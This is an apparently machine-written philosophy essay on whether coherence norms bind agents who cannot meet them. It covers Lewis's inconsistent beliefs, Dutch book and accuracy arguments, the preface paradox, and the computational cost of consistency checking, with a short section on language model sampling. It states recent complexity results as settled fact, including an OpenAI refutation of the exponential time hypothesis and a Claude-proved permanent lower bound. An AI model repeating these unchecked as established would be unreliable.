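# Whether coherence norms bind agents who cannot meet them, and what inconsistency in language models shows

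## What do norms of coherent belief require?

A coherence norm is a requirement on how an agent's beliefs fit together, regardless of the evidence for each of them. The most familiar one forbids believing things that contradict each other. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), admitted that he had broken it. He used to think that Nassau Street, in Princeton, ran roughly east-west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. If the street is at most 20 degrees off east-west and the railway is at most 20 degrees off north-south, the angle between them is at least 90 − 40 = 50 degrees, so they cannot be roughly parallel.

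Lewis held all three beliefs anyway. He did not believe their conjunction, which is blatantly absurd, and he explained this by saying that he drew on different beliefs in different situations. Once he brought the three together, he changed his mind and concluded that the street and the railway both run roughly northeast-southwest.

In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan makes it seem less odd to credit someone with all three beliefs by imagining how Lewis might have behaved. When someone on Nassau Street asks him which way is north, he points at right angles to the street. On the train, he points along the tracks. To get from the street to the tracks, he sets off at right angles to the street, as one does between parallel lines. Each habit makes sense if he has the corresponding belief, and it is hard to explain all of them if one of the beliefs is missing.

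### Belief, credence and the norms on each

Belief in this example is all-or-nothing: an agent either believes a proposition or does not. Write $B$ for the set of everything the agent believes. Then "the agent believes $p$" is just

$$p \in B.$$

Not believing $p$ is weaker than believing that $p$ is false. Someone who has never heard of Nassau Street has no belief about it either way.

A set of beliefs is *consistent* when all of them could be true together, which means that there is at least one possible situation $w$ in which every member is true:

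$$\exists w \; \forall p \in B : \; p \text{ is true in } w.$$

A set of beliefs can be consistent even if every belief in it is false. Lewis's three beliefs are inconsistent because no possible layout of Princeton would make them all true.

*Closure* asks for more. A set of beliefs is closed when it contains everything that follows logically from its members. With $\models$ for "logically entails":

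$$\text{if } B \models q, \text{ then } q \in B.$$

An agent that fully met this condition would be logically omniscient. It would believe every consequence of its beliefs and every logical truth, since logical truths follow from anything. Lewis failed to meet this condition too, because his first two beliefs imply that the street and the railway are *not* parallel, and he had not drawn that conclusion.

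Steinberger (2019), in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, distinguishes consistency, which does not require anyone to draw conclusions, from closure, which does not by itself prohibit contradictions. But had Lewis obeyed closure while keeping his three beliefs, he would have believed both that the lines were parallel and that they were not. If to disbelieve a claim is to believe its negation, and nobody ought to believe and disbelieve the same thing, then an agent who owes closure owes consistency as well. In classical logic, an inconsistent set of premises entails every proposition, so an inconsistent agent who obeyed closure would believe everything, which Lewis pointed out he had not done.

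Many opinions are not all-or-nothing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* the running example is a speaker who strongly believes that he is alive, is fairly confident of surviving until his next conference talk, and is less confident that the talk will go well. A *credence* is the strength of a belief, given as a number from 0 to 1:

$$cr(p) \in [0,1].$$

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) warn against confusing a credence with a belief about chances. Someone with a credence of 0.99 that Paris is in France believes very firmly that it is. Believing that there is a 99% chance of Paris being in France is a different attitude, which could itself be held firmly or weakly.

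Credences are *probabilistically coherent* when they obey the axioms of probability. None of them is negative, a proposition that is bound to be true gets 1, and for any two propositions that cannot both be true

$$cr(p \text{ or } q) = cr(p) + cr(q).$$

Coherence requires an agent's credences in a proposition and in its negation to add up to exactly 1. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain tomorrow and 0.41 in no rain is incoherent, because the two add up to 1.01.

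The same arithmetic applies to Lewis's three claims. At most two of them can be true, so coherent credences in the three can add up to at most 2. If he was 90% confident of each, his credences added up to 2.7. To be coherent and equally confident of all three, he could be at most two-thirds confident of each.

### Coherence and evidence

We can tell that Lewis had gone wrong somewhere without looking at a map of Princeton, but we would need the map to tell where. This illustrates how coherence norms differ from norms of responding to evidence. Philosophers call the first kind *structural rationality*, which is a matter of attitudes fitting together, and the second *substantive rationality*, which is a matter of responding properly to reasons. For beliefs, those reasons are mostly evidence.

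Each kind of fault can be spotted without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal will think the first belief is the bad one, an anarcho-capitalist will think the second is, and a third observer may have no view on taxation, but all three can agree that Ravi's beliefs are inconsistent. Conversely, a baseball fan may believe that the Orioles will win today because she sincerely overrates weak evidence. Her evidence is too weak to support the belief, but nothing else she believes conflicts with it.

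Some philosophers challenge this distinction, holding that incoherence is only ever a sign that at least one of the beliefs involved lacks support. Even they can grant that we can detect incoherence before knowing which belief lacks support, and the distinction requires only that for now.

### A ban or an instruction

Lewis ought not to have held that combination of beliefs. Was there one in particular that he ought to have dropped? Write $p$ for "the street runs east-west", $q$ for "the railway runs north-south", $r$ for "they are parallel", and $O$ for "it ought to be that". One reading of the consistency norm is a ban on the combination:

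$$O\,\neg(p \in B \text{ and } q \in B \text{ and } r \in B).$$

Another reading makes it an instruction, conditional on what the agent already believes:

$$\text{if } p \in B \text{ and } q \in B, \text{ then } O(r \notin B).$$

Philosophers call the ban a wide-scope requirement because the "ought" applies to the whole combination. They call the instruction a narrow-scope requirement because the "ought" applies only to the last part.

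The instruction would have required Lewis to give up his belief that the street and the railway were parallel, the only one of the three that was true. The choice of $r$ is also arbitrary, because for any two of the beliefs, a matching instruction requires giving up the third. An agent who obeyed all these instructions would lose all three beliefs. The ban instead leaves Lewis free to look at a map and decide from the evidence which belief to give up.

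Closure raises the same issue. Suppose Ali believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. Closure is bad advice if it instructs him to believe that he can fly. But if it only forbids him to hold the two beliefs without the conclusion, he can comply by giving up the belief that he is Superman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* includes another objection to treating closure as an instruction, due to John Broome. Every proposition entails itself, so people would be required to believe whatever they already believe.

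Defenders of the narrow-scope reading can reasonably reply that a ban treats every way out of a conflict as equally good, when sometimes one is plainly better. Suppose a woman believes she ought to apologise but does not intend to. Forming the intention because of the belief looks rational, while dropping the belief because she lacks the intention looks like making excuses. But this reply relies on cases where one attitude is supposed to be based on another, as intentions are supposed to be based on beliefs about what one ought to do. None of Lewis's three beliefs about Princeton has that kind of priority over the others, so the ban seems the better reading for conflicts like his.

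### What it means for a norm to bind someone

Even if the ban applied to Lewis, saying that it bound him could mean quite different things. Steinberger argues that philosophers debating the authority of logic have often talked past one another by conflating these meanings.

Saying that a coherence norm binds you can mean that it is a directive, a rule you are to use in working out what to believe. You have to be able to mostly follow a directive. If you can't tell whether you are breaking it, it gives you no guidance. For this reason Steinberger ties directives to what follows from a person's beliefs *in that person's best estimation*, rather than to everything those beliefs entail.

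It can also mean that your state is defective if it does not meet the standard. Steinberger calls this an evaluation. The state can be defective even if you don't know about the defect or can't do anything about it, just as a belief can be false even if the believer has no way to find out.

Saying that a norm binds you can also mean that you deserve criticism for falling short of it, which Steinberger calls an appraisal. Blame depends on what someone could reasonably have been expected to notice. A layman is not at fault for missing a mathematical relationship that a mathematician would see at once. Similarly, a teacher may fairly criticise a logic student for missing a derivation only if the student already had the tools for it.

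Steinberger uses an example from outside logic to show how evaluating an act, blaming the person who did it and guiding his choice differ. A man lends his bicycle to a friend whose car has broken down, and she dies in an accident on the way to work. By the utilitarian standard that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, lending the bicycle was wrong. But nobody would blame him for it, and the standard gave him no useful guidance that morning because he could not have foreseen the accident.

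The same distinctions apply to Lewis's case. The evaluation is that his beliefs were defective for as long as he held all three. The directive "do not hold these three together" was of little use to him until he considered all three at once, when it became very useful. How much criticism he deserved is less clear, but perhaps he deserved a little, because the geometry is easy and he had presumably walked the area.

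*Ought implies can* is the principle that an agent is required to do only what it is able to do. The principle is plausible for directives, and something like it is plausible for blame. Steinberger denies that it holds for evaluations. On his view, ordinary people may at best be able to approximate an evaluative standard.

### Arational, irrational, rational

All of this assumes that there is an agent to whom the norm applies. Hofweber and colleagues contrast a toaster with a person who has contradictory beliefs. Neither is rational, because being rational requires both being subject to norms of rationality and meeting them. The person is *irrational* because the norms apply to her and she falls short of them, whereas the toaster is *arational* because the norms do not apply to it at all.

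Something can have contradictory contents without being irrational. A drawer might hold two street maps of Princeton, one showing Nassau Street running east-west and the other showing it running northeast-southwest. At least one of the maps is wrong, but the drawer has made no mistake because it doesn't believe either map. Lewis had made a mistake, because he believed things that conflicted in much the same way.

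### Language models

It is not obvious which of these descriptions fits a language model. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers first *pre-train* the model on a very large body of text, adjusting it until its probabilities match the way such text tends to continue. Then they *fine-tune* it, training it further for a particular use. In one common method, people rate the model's outputs, and developers use the ratings to train the model towards the kind of answer that scores well, which can include truthful answers. The *prompt* is the text a user supplies. The *context window* is the limit on how much text the model can take into account at once. Text from an earlier conversation is not included unless someone adds it. To generate an answer, the software picks a next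 token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This is *sampling*, and because it usually involves chance, the same prompt can produce "yes" on one run and "no" on the next. Many recent systems also write out intermediate reasoning before the final answer, a technique that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), has brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

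### Two questions

Lewis was able to repair his beliefs, and he did. Most agents can't do the same for most of what they believe. People hold too many beliefs to check them all against each other, and some contradictions are too hard for anyone to find. Does inability cancel the norm, or does the norm still bind those who cannot meet it, in at least one of the senses above?

The other question is what, if anything, inconsistent answers show about the language model that produced them. Suppose someone asks a model in three separate conversations whether Nassau Street runs east-west, whether the railway runs north-south, and whether the two are parallel, and it answers "yes" each time. The model might be in Lewis's position, it might be more like the drawer, or one of the answers might be due to chance in sampling.

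## Why is incoherence a fault, and is it always one?

Lewis's beliefs about Princeton were defective while he held all three, and he could have fixed them with a little thought. Whether incoherent beliefs are also defective in someone who couldn't have done better depends partly on what is bad about incoherence. If incoherence were only a failure to follow a rule, inability would be a good excuse. But philosophers who defend coherence norms have usually looked for some harm that comes with incoherent beliefs, and a harm may be there whether or not anyone could have prevented it. The two main harms they propose are a guaranteed loss at betting and needless inaccuracy.

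### Bets that are sure to lose

A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by an agent's own credences but together guarantee the agent a loss. Suppose Nadia has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. By her credences, 60 cents is a fair price for each of two tickets, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and gets $1 back, because exactly one ticket will pay out, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If her credences were 0.4 and 0.4 instead, she would think it fair to sell both tickets for a total of 80 cents, and she would again lose 20 cents because she would owe the buyer $1.

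Coherent credences protect her from this. Say her credence in rain is $a$ and her credence in no rain is $1-a$, and she buys $x$ tickets on rain and $y$ on no rain. She pays

$$ax + (1-a)y$$

and gets back $x$ dollars if it rains and $y$ dollars if it doesn't. The price is a weighted average of the two possible returns, so it can't be higher than both of them.

The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. Philosophers have since argued about what he meant it to show.

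*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) separates two premises that the Dutch book argument needs. The first is that someone with credence $cr(p)$ ought to pay $cr(p) \times S$ for a bet that returns $S$ if $p$ is true and nothing otherwise. The second, the *package principle*, is that someone who ought to pay $X$ for one bet and $Y$ for another ought to pay $X + Y$ for the two together.

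The package principle is easier to doubt. After buying the first ticket, Nadia might notice that the pair is worth only a dollar and escape the loss by refusing to pay 60 cents for the second. But she would be valuing the same thing at $1.20 when she adds up the two tickets and at $1 when she thinks of it as a sure dollar. Ramsey, and later Brian Skyrms, took this inconsistency to be the real fault and the lost money to be a vivid illustration of it.

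A more familiar objection is that no bookmaker knows Nadia's credences and can force her to bet on them. Even if one could, it isn't clear what that would have to do with the quality of her beliefs. *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (Joyce 1998) quotes a complaint by Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara that a guaranteed loss is irrelevant to whether the beliefs are true.

Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, agrees that there are no such bookmakers but tries to save the argument. He says that a credence makes certain odds fair, other things being equal. With a credence of 2/3, it is fair to stake $200 against someone else's $100. That doesn't oblige anyone to take the bet, since a person might hate risk or need the $200 for rent. But if someone who knew nothing about how the world will go could work out how to make a certain profit from a set of odds, Christensen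 argues, something is wrong with the odds, and also with any one person's beliefs that make all of them fair. We can find the fault in Nadia's credences before we know tomorrow's weather, so the fault can't be that they fit the weather badly.

He also explains why the fault in incoherence can't lie only in what people are willing to pay. Creatures with beliefs but no preferences would never bet, and no price would seem better or worse to them. But if they were more confident of $p$ than of "$p$ or $q$", there would still be something wrong with their beliefs.

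This seems right to me about the creatures, but the argument from odds is not a proof, as Christensen himself says.

The argument moves from odds that are each fair to the demand that they be fair as a set, and anyone who doubted the package principle can also doubt this step.

### Needless inaccuracy

Joyce wanted to explain why incoherence is a fault without appealing to betting. He compares credences to estimates. If a baseball player gets five hits, an estimate of three was better than an estimate of two, whereas *guesses* of three and two would both be wrong. An estimate of 3.27 hits can be sensible even though it can't be exactly right. Joyce treats a credence as an estimate of a proposition's truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false, so a credence is more accurate the closer it is to that value.

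The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for grading weather forecasts, measures the distance. For credences $cr$ in a possible situation $w$, with $v_w(p)$ for the truth value of $p$ in that situation, it is

$$\text{Brier}(cr, w) = \sum_{p} \big(v_w(p) - cr(p)\big)^2.$$

The score is a penalty, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. (Joyce averages over the propositions instead of summing, which would halve every score below but not affect the comparisons.) If it rains, Nadia's penalty is $(1-0.6)^2 = 0.16$ for her 0.6 in rain and $(0-0.6)^2 = 0.36$ for her 0.6 in no rain, for a total of 0.52. If it stays dry, the two penalties swap and the total is the same.

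| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.02 |

With 0.5 and 0.5 she would have scored 0.50 either way. Joyce's own example is the pair 0.6 and 0.2, which does worse than 0.7 and 0.3 in both kinds of weather. One option *dominates* another when it does better however things turn out.

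A picture shows why this always happens. Draw a square with credence in rain along one side and credence in no rain along the other. The coherent pairs lie on the diagonal from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and its two ends are the two ways the weather could go. From any point off the diagonal, the shortest path to the diagonal brings you closer to both ends. The reduction in the Brier score is the same in either case:

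$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(cr(p) + cr(\neg p) - 1\big)^2.$$

For Nadia, that is half of 0.2 squared, or 0.02. For someone with credences of 0.6 and 0.41, it is only 0.00005.

All this depends on squaring the errors. If we added them without squaring, 0.6 and 0.6 would score $0.4 + 0.6 = 1$, and so would 0.5 and 0.5. Nadia would then gain nothing by becoming coherent. So Joyce can't just assume the Brier score. Instead, he argues for six conditions on any reasonable measure of inaccuracy, and proves that under every measure that meets them, each incoherent set of credences is dominated by a coherent one.

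Simple addition fails one of the six, which Joyce calls Weak Convexity. It requires that if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is more accurate than either. His reason is that if changing your credences leaves you no more accurate, making twice the change in the same direction shouldn't help. That is plausible, but it only rules out the larger change being more accurate. It gives someone who thinks plain distance is a good measure of error little reason to accept that the halfway point must be strictly more accurate than both ends, and Joyce's conclusion depends on excluding plain distance.

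### Avoiding incoherence and being coherent

Even if Joyce is right about the measure, the dominance argument may support only "avoid being incoherent", and not "be coherent". Credences of 0.1 and 0.9, in the last row of the table, are coherent, but if it rains they score 1.62, about three times as bad as Nadia's 0.52. The argument gives Nadia a reason to give up her present credences and a reason to prefer 0.5 and 0.5 to them, but no reason to adopt 0.1 and 0.9.

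This helps answer a well-known objection from the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who denies that there is any reason to be coherent as such. He argues that what matters is believing what is likely to be true, and that a coherent set of beliefs can be entirely false. He may be right that coherence alone is no reason to hold a set of beliefs. Joyce may still be right that there is a reason against holding any incoherent set, because a reason to avoid one set of beliefs isn't a reason to adopt just any alternative.

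One could reply by treating all the coherent states as a single option, "being coherent somehow", though this adds very little. A decisive reason against incoherence would then be a reason for that option, since it is the only alternative, but being coherent somehow requires no more than avoiding incoherence.

### How much inconsistency accuracy allows

The same approach works for all-or-nothing beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives each true belief a value of $R$, each false belief a value of $-W$, and suspending judgment a value of 0. Suppose false beliefs are worse than true ones are good, so $W > R$. Someone who believes two claims that can't both be true then gets at most $R - W$, which is less than the 0 she would get in every possible situation by suspending judgment on both.

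The argument weakens as the number of beliefs grows. At most two of Lewis's three beliefs could be true, so his best possible score was $2R - W$. Suspending judgment on all three dominates his position only if a false belief is more than twice as bad as a true one is good. For a set of $n$ beliefs that can't all be true, the best possible score is $(n-1)R - W$, which is positive for large enough $n$, however large $W$ is. Concern for accuracy can therefore rule out a flat contradiction but still allow inconsistency spread over many beliefs.

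### The preface paradox

Many careful people have beliefs like that. In 1965 David Makinson described an author who believes every claim in her book but admits in the preface that there are bound to be mistakes. Say the book contains 300 claims, she has credence 0.99 in each, and the claims are independent of one another. Her credence that all of them are true should be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

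So she should be about 95% confident that at least one is false. If she believes each claim and also believes that the book contains an error, she has 301 beliefs that can't all be true.

Consider a writer who believes each claim in her book but also believes that the book contains a mistake. Her credences are coherent. She breaks only the norm requiring consistent beliefs, and it is hard to see what she should do about it. She could drop some claims at random, but they are all equally well supported. She could give up all of them, which seems absurd after years of research. Or she could deny that the book contains any mistake, which would be arrogant.

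According to the *Lockean thesis*, which Richard Foley formulated explicitly, it is rational to believe a claim when it is rational to have a high enough credence in it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the scoring system above leads to the same view, with a threshold of $W/(R+W)$. Suppose a true belief earns 1 point and a false one loses 10. The threshold is then about 0.91. Each of the author's 300 claims has an expected value of $0.99 - 0.10 = 0.89$ points, and the belief that there is an error somewhere adds another 0.46. Dropping any of the 301 beliefs would lower her expected score, even if she had a perfect memory and made no logical mistakes.

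Some philosophers think that belief takes more than a high credence, and they might hope this lets them avoid the result. Littlejohn (2024), in *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?*, agrees with them about belief but argues that inconsistency can still be rational. He is interested in the kind of belief that turns fear into grief. If you knew that all but one of the many prisoners in a yard attacked a guard, you might be almost certain that your uncle Vic, who was among them, took part. Littlejohn doesn't think this would entitle you to blame Vic. A letter from an aunt who saw him do it could entitle you to, even if it left you less confident.

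Suppose you receive a hundred letters from reliable relatives, each reporting a different death. Your credence in each is 0.95, so you expect about five to be wrong. It still seems right to believe each letter and to grieve for each person. Then a reliable source tells you that exactly one of the hundred is mistaken, and your credence in each letter rises to 0.99. If the consistency norm holds without exception, you are no longer allowed to believe them all, even though you have just learned that more of them are true than you expected.

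I find

 that one of my hundred beliefs is false, so I must give up all of them: that would be an odd way to reason, especially for someone who was already nearly sure of an error. Before the news, the chance that all hundred letters were right was $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. A defender of the norm has to say that losing this last 0.6% matters more than cutting the expected number of mistakes from five to one.

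Martin Smith, whose objection Littlejohn discusses, thinks that certainty of error makes a difference. Suppose 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot and only one of them paid. Convicting all 100 would mean deliberately convicting an innocent person, even if nobody knows who it is. Believing all the letters while knowing that one is wrong looks similar. Littlejohn answers that we should judge beliefs one at a time. For each letter, you choose between believing something very probably true and suspending judgment, and you never accept a claim you know to be false.

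This answer won't persuade anyone who accepts the consistency norm, since that norm applies to the whole collection of beliefs. The case of the letters is more persuasive because the collection as a whole has improved too, so the case doesn't rely on judging beliefs one at a time.

### Lai's reply

Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, argues that no rational beliefs are inconsistent in the preface case. He considers whether Anna, the author in his example, has a unified mind, in which every belief is available for every purpose. If she doesn't, Lai says, the consistency norm doesn't apply to her, because it presupposes a unified mind. We then have no basis for calling her beliefs inconsistent, so they remain consistent. If her mind is unified, she has all her claims and her reasons for them in view at once, and she has no justification for believing that one is false. Lai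 compares her to someone who has written a two-sentence book and remembers exactly why he believes each sentence. It would be absurd for him to add a preface apologising for errors.

Neither half of the argument works. Whichever norms apply to Anna, her beliefs are inconsistent because they couldn't all be true together. Similarly, an ambulance that is exempt from the speed limit may still be going at 90 miles an hour. If Lai is right about what the norm presupposes, Anna is not at *fault* for being inconsistent, which is a different conclusion from the one he draws.

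The mistake in the other half is to confuse knowing your own mind with being right about the world. Lai gives the unified Anna unlimited memory and computing power, but neither would enable her to know whether a parish register from 1740 is accurate. If she has credence 0.99 in each of 300 independent claims, better arithmetic will only make it clearer that there is probably a mistake. The two-sentence book is different because it is short. At 0.99 per claim, it has about a 2% chance of containing an error, compared with 95% for the 300-claim book. In Littlejohn's version of the paradox, friends write facts in a visitor's book, the last of them writes that an earlier entry is wrong, and everyone has memorised the whole book. It still seems reasonable to believe every entry.

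Lai anticipates the objection that Anna might be missing some evidence, and replies that taking such possibilities seriously leads to scepticism about everything, even about whether the room you just left still has furniture. But an ordinary error rate of 1% is enough reason for doubt, without any thieves or evil demons, and Anna can allow for it while still believing each of her claims.

### Which inconsistencies are still faults

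Even if the preface author is rational, Lewis may not have been. Her credences support all 301 of her beliefs. Lewis couldn't coherently have been more than two-thirds confident of each of his three claims, so if belief requires more confidence than that, no coherent credences could have supported all three of his beliefs.

This suggests replacing the consistency norm with a requirement that some coherent set of credences would put all your beliefs above the threshold for belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a norm of roughly this form, for which Daniel Rothschild has given a dominance argument. With a threshold of 0.9, the requirement forbids every inconsistent set of nine beliefs or fewer and allows some larger ones. The preface paradox is a good reason to give up the demand for complete consistency, but it is no reason to accept contradictions among a few beliefs,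 and it doesn't count against probabilistic coherence.

### Agents who cannot comply

Suppose Nadia's two credences are about mathematics instead of the weather. She has credence 0.6 in a long statement and 0.6 in a second statement that is equivalent to the negation of the first, but the shortest proof of this equivalence is too long for anyone to check. Tickets on the two statements still cost her $1.20 in total and return $1. Her Brier score is still 0.52, while credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have scored 0.50. Neither the loss nor the score depends on whether she could have worked out the equivalence.

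An incoherent agent can avoid losing money by refusing to bet, which doesn't require coherence. On Christensen's reading, the defect is in her beliefs, so refusing to bet doesn't remove it. Joyce's approach suggests the same conclusion. He remarks that we should judge our full beliefs by whether they are true, including those we can't help holding, and it would be strange to judge credences more leniently.

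Inability does affect the step from "this state is worse" to "leave it". Decision theorists apply the rule against dominated options only to the options an agent actually has. If Nadia can't reach credences of 0.5 and 0.5, the rule doesn't require her to adopt them, although her credences remain less accurate than those would have been. In Steinberger's terms, the evaluation still holds but the directive no longer applies. Someone who knows about a conflict but can't remove it completely may still have reason to reduce it, because a smaller conflict has a lower inaccuracy score, which is 0.505 for credences of 0.55 and 0.55.

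The preface author can see that her beliefs are inconsistent, but by her own credences, every way of removing the inconsistency would leave her with worse beliefs. She therefore doesn't need inability as an excuse for keeping it.

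## How coherent can a finite mind be?

The proof connecting Nadia's two mathematical opinions was too long for anyone to check, so she could not have found the conflict between them, whereas Lewis could have found his in a minute. Before asking whether inability excuses anyone, we need to know what prevents agents from meeting a coherence norm, and this differs for closure, consistency and probabilistic coherence.

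### Too many consequences

Any belief has infinitely many consequences. If Nassau Street is in Princeton, then it is in Princeton or the moon is made of cheese, and another consequence follows for every sentence we could put after the "or". Closure requires Lewis to believe all of them, but a finite memory cannot store them one by one. As Hoek remarks in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, a creature would need an infinite memory and instantaneous computation to be ideally rational.

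One reply is that people believe many things they have never stored. For example, most readers already believed that Lewis was less than five metres tall. If believing something only requires being ready to agree when asked, a finite mind can have infinitely many beliefs. But this only covers consequences that people would recognise straight away. Hoek's example is Joe, who believes that a box contains exactly thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs each. If someone asks Joe whether the box holds 156 eggs, he has to multiply before he can answer.

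The philosopher Gilbert Harman had a different objection to closure. He argued that even if we could believe every consequence of our beliefs, we would have no reason to, because most of them would be useless clutter. In *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, Cherniak (1983) makes a similar point about information in general, noting that someone could spend a lifetime collecting facts of no foreseeable use.

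Reading closure as a ban doesn't avoid this objection. Lewis could then comply either by adding all the consequences about cheese or by ceasing to believe that Nassau Street is in Princeton, and he has no good reason to do either. The objection is weaker when the consequences matter to someone. If Joe is about to sell the eggs, for example, he has good reason to multiply. The objection doesn't apply to consistency, because consistency never requires anyone to add a belief.

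### Searching for a contradiction

A finite mind can be consistent without checking its beliefs. If they all happen to be true, they are consistent. Believing almost nothing also makes inconsistency less likely. It is much harder to hold a normal number of beliefs and find out whether they are consistent.

The most direct method is a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for the propositions involved. Each new proposition doubles the number of rows, because it can be true or false in every existing row, so $n$ propositions need $2^n$ rows. One row where all the beliefs are true shows that they are consistent, but to show that they are inconsistent we have to check every row.

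Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, worked out how far an ideal computer could get. It checks one row in the time light takes to cross a proton, and it runs for 20 billion years, which was his figure for the age of the universe. That gives it just under $2 \times 10^{41}$ rows. A table for 138 independent propositions has

$$2^{138} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{41}$$

rows, so the computer wouldn't finish. It could just manage 137. Making it a thousand times faster would add only ten more propositions, and using today's estimate of 13.8 billion years would take away only one. Cherniak's rough estimate of the contents of a human mind is between one and ten million items.

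The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports this result as being about *pairs* of beliefs, and mistakenly says that 140 beliefs make about $1.4 \times 10^{42}$ pairs. That is the number of rows in the table. There are only 9,730 pairs, which a person could check in a few days. But checking pairs isn't enough, because any two of Lewis's beliefs about Princeton could be true together, and the conflict appears only when all three are compared.

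Cherniak's calculation shows that one method is unworkable, but there may be better ones. Suppose the 138 propositions fall into 23 groups of six, and no belief connects one group with another. Each group then needs a truth table of only 64 rows, for a total of 1,472 rows, few enough to do by hand. A person's beliefs about baseball and about the streets of Princeton may well be separate in this way. But we can take this shortcut only if we already know which beliefs are unconnected.

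### What NP-completeness implies

Computer scientists call the general problem *satisfiability*. The task is to decide whether any row of the truth table makes a formula true, when the formula is built from simple propositions with "and", "or" and "not". Satisfiability belongs to NP, the class of problems for which every correct "yes" answer has evidence that we can check in *polynomial time*. This means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. For satisfiability, the evidence is a row that makes the formula true. Satisfiability is also *NP-complete*, which means that a polynomial-time method for solving it would give us one for every other problem in NP.

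A truth table takes exponential time to check consistency, but a faster method may exist, because nobody has proved that NP-complete problems like this one lack polynomial-time methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the claim that no such methods exist as a famous conjecture, and it was still open in December 2026.

Even if the conjecture is true, the time needed could grow more slowly than an exponential. Many results in the field used to rest on the *exponential time hypothesis*, which says that there is some $c > 0$ for which satisfiability takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps, even when the formula is a list of conditions with only three propositions in each. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that this is false. For conditions of any fixed length, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running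 time of the new method as a polynomial multiplied by

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent still grows with $n$, but more slowly than $n$ itself.

This makes no difference to anyone's actual beliefs. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the new method is still an exhaustive search on every problem with fewer than $2^{131071}$ propositions and conditions. The observable universe contains only about $2^{266}$ atoms.

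NP-completeness also concerns the worst cases, and many cases are much easier. Deciding whether a round trip through a set of places can be shorter than a given length is NP-complete too. Yet researchers found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden and by 2004 had proved that no shorter one exists (Eurasia Review, *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, 2026). The work took the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer, far less than trying every route would have taken. So we can't infer from NP-completeness that a particular person's beliefs are hard to check. We have no method known to be fast for every set of beliefs anyone might have.

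### When no method exists

Truth tables cover only "and", "or", "not" and similar connectives. Ordinary beliefs also involve "every" and "some", which *first-order logic* covers. In 1936 Alonzo Church proved that no algorithm, however fast the computer running it, can determine for every set of premises and every sentence of first-order logic whether the sentence follows from the premises.

If a set of beliefs is inconsistent, a machine that works through all possible proofs in order will eventually reach a contradiction. If the set is consistent, the machine may run forever, and we can never conclude that there is no contradiction just because it hasn't found one yet. We can still settle many particular cases, often easily. Cherniak was surprised to find no earlier discussion of what the theorem means for philosophers' ideal reasoners, who would need powers that no algorithm has.

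### Exact probabilities

Probabilistic coherence needs more than a search for one good row. A coherent credence in a complex claim is the sum of the credences in all the situations where the claim is true. If an agent thinks all $2^n$ situations equally likely, then for any claim $p$

$$cr(p) = \frac{\text{number of rows that make } p \text{ true}}{2^n}.$$

To get the exact figure, the agent has to count the rows. The count is above zero exactly when $p$ is satisfiable, so anyone who could always count quickly could always check consistency quickly.

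Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. Suppose a manager assigns $n$ workers to $n$ jobs at random, and each worker can do only some of the jobs. Fast methods can find an assignment that suits everyone, if one exists. But the exact probability that a random assignment suits everyone depends on a number called the *permanent* of the table showing who can do what. An internal Claude model has proved that no calculation using only additions and multiplications can produce the permanent of every table in polynomially many steps, as described in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. The proof leaves open whether some other kind of method is fast.

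The problem is worse in first-order logic. If an agent has credence 1 in every logical truth and a lower credence in everything else, no program can compute its credences exactly. We could use such a program to tell which sentences are logical truths, and Church's theorem rules that out. *On Learning to Prove* (2019) proves a result of this kind for one way of assigning credences to first-order sentences.

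Still, coherence by itself can take little computation. It takes much more to be coherent while also taking proper account of the evidence. Suppose Nadia picks 100 rows of a truth table at random and sets her credence in any claim to the fraction of those rows in which it is true. Her credences will obey the axioms of probability exactly, and she can work out any one of them quickly. But she will be certain of whatever happens to be true in all 100 rows, even if it is not a logical truth. If she wants her credences to fit complicated things she already knows, she has to find rows in which those things are true, and that is the satisfiability problem again.

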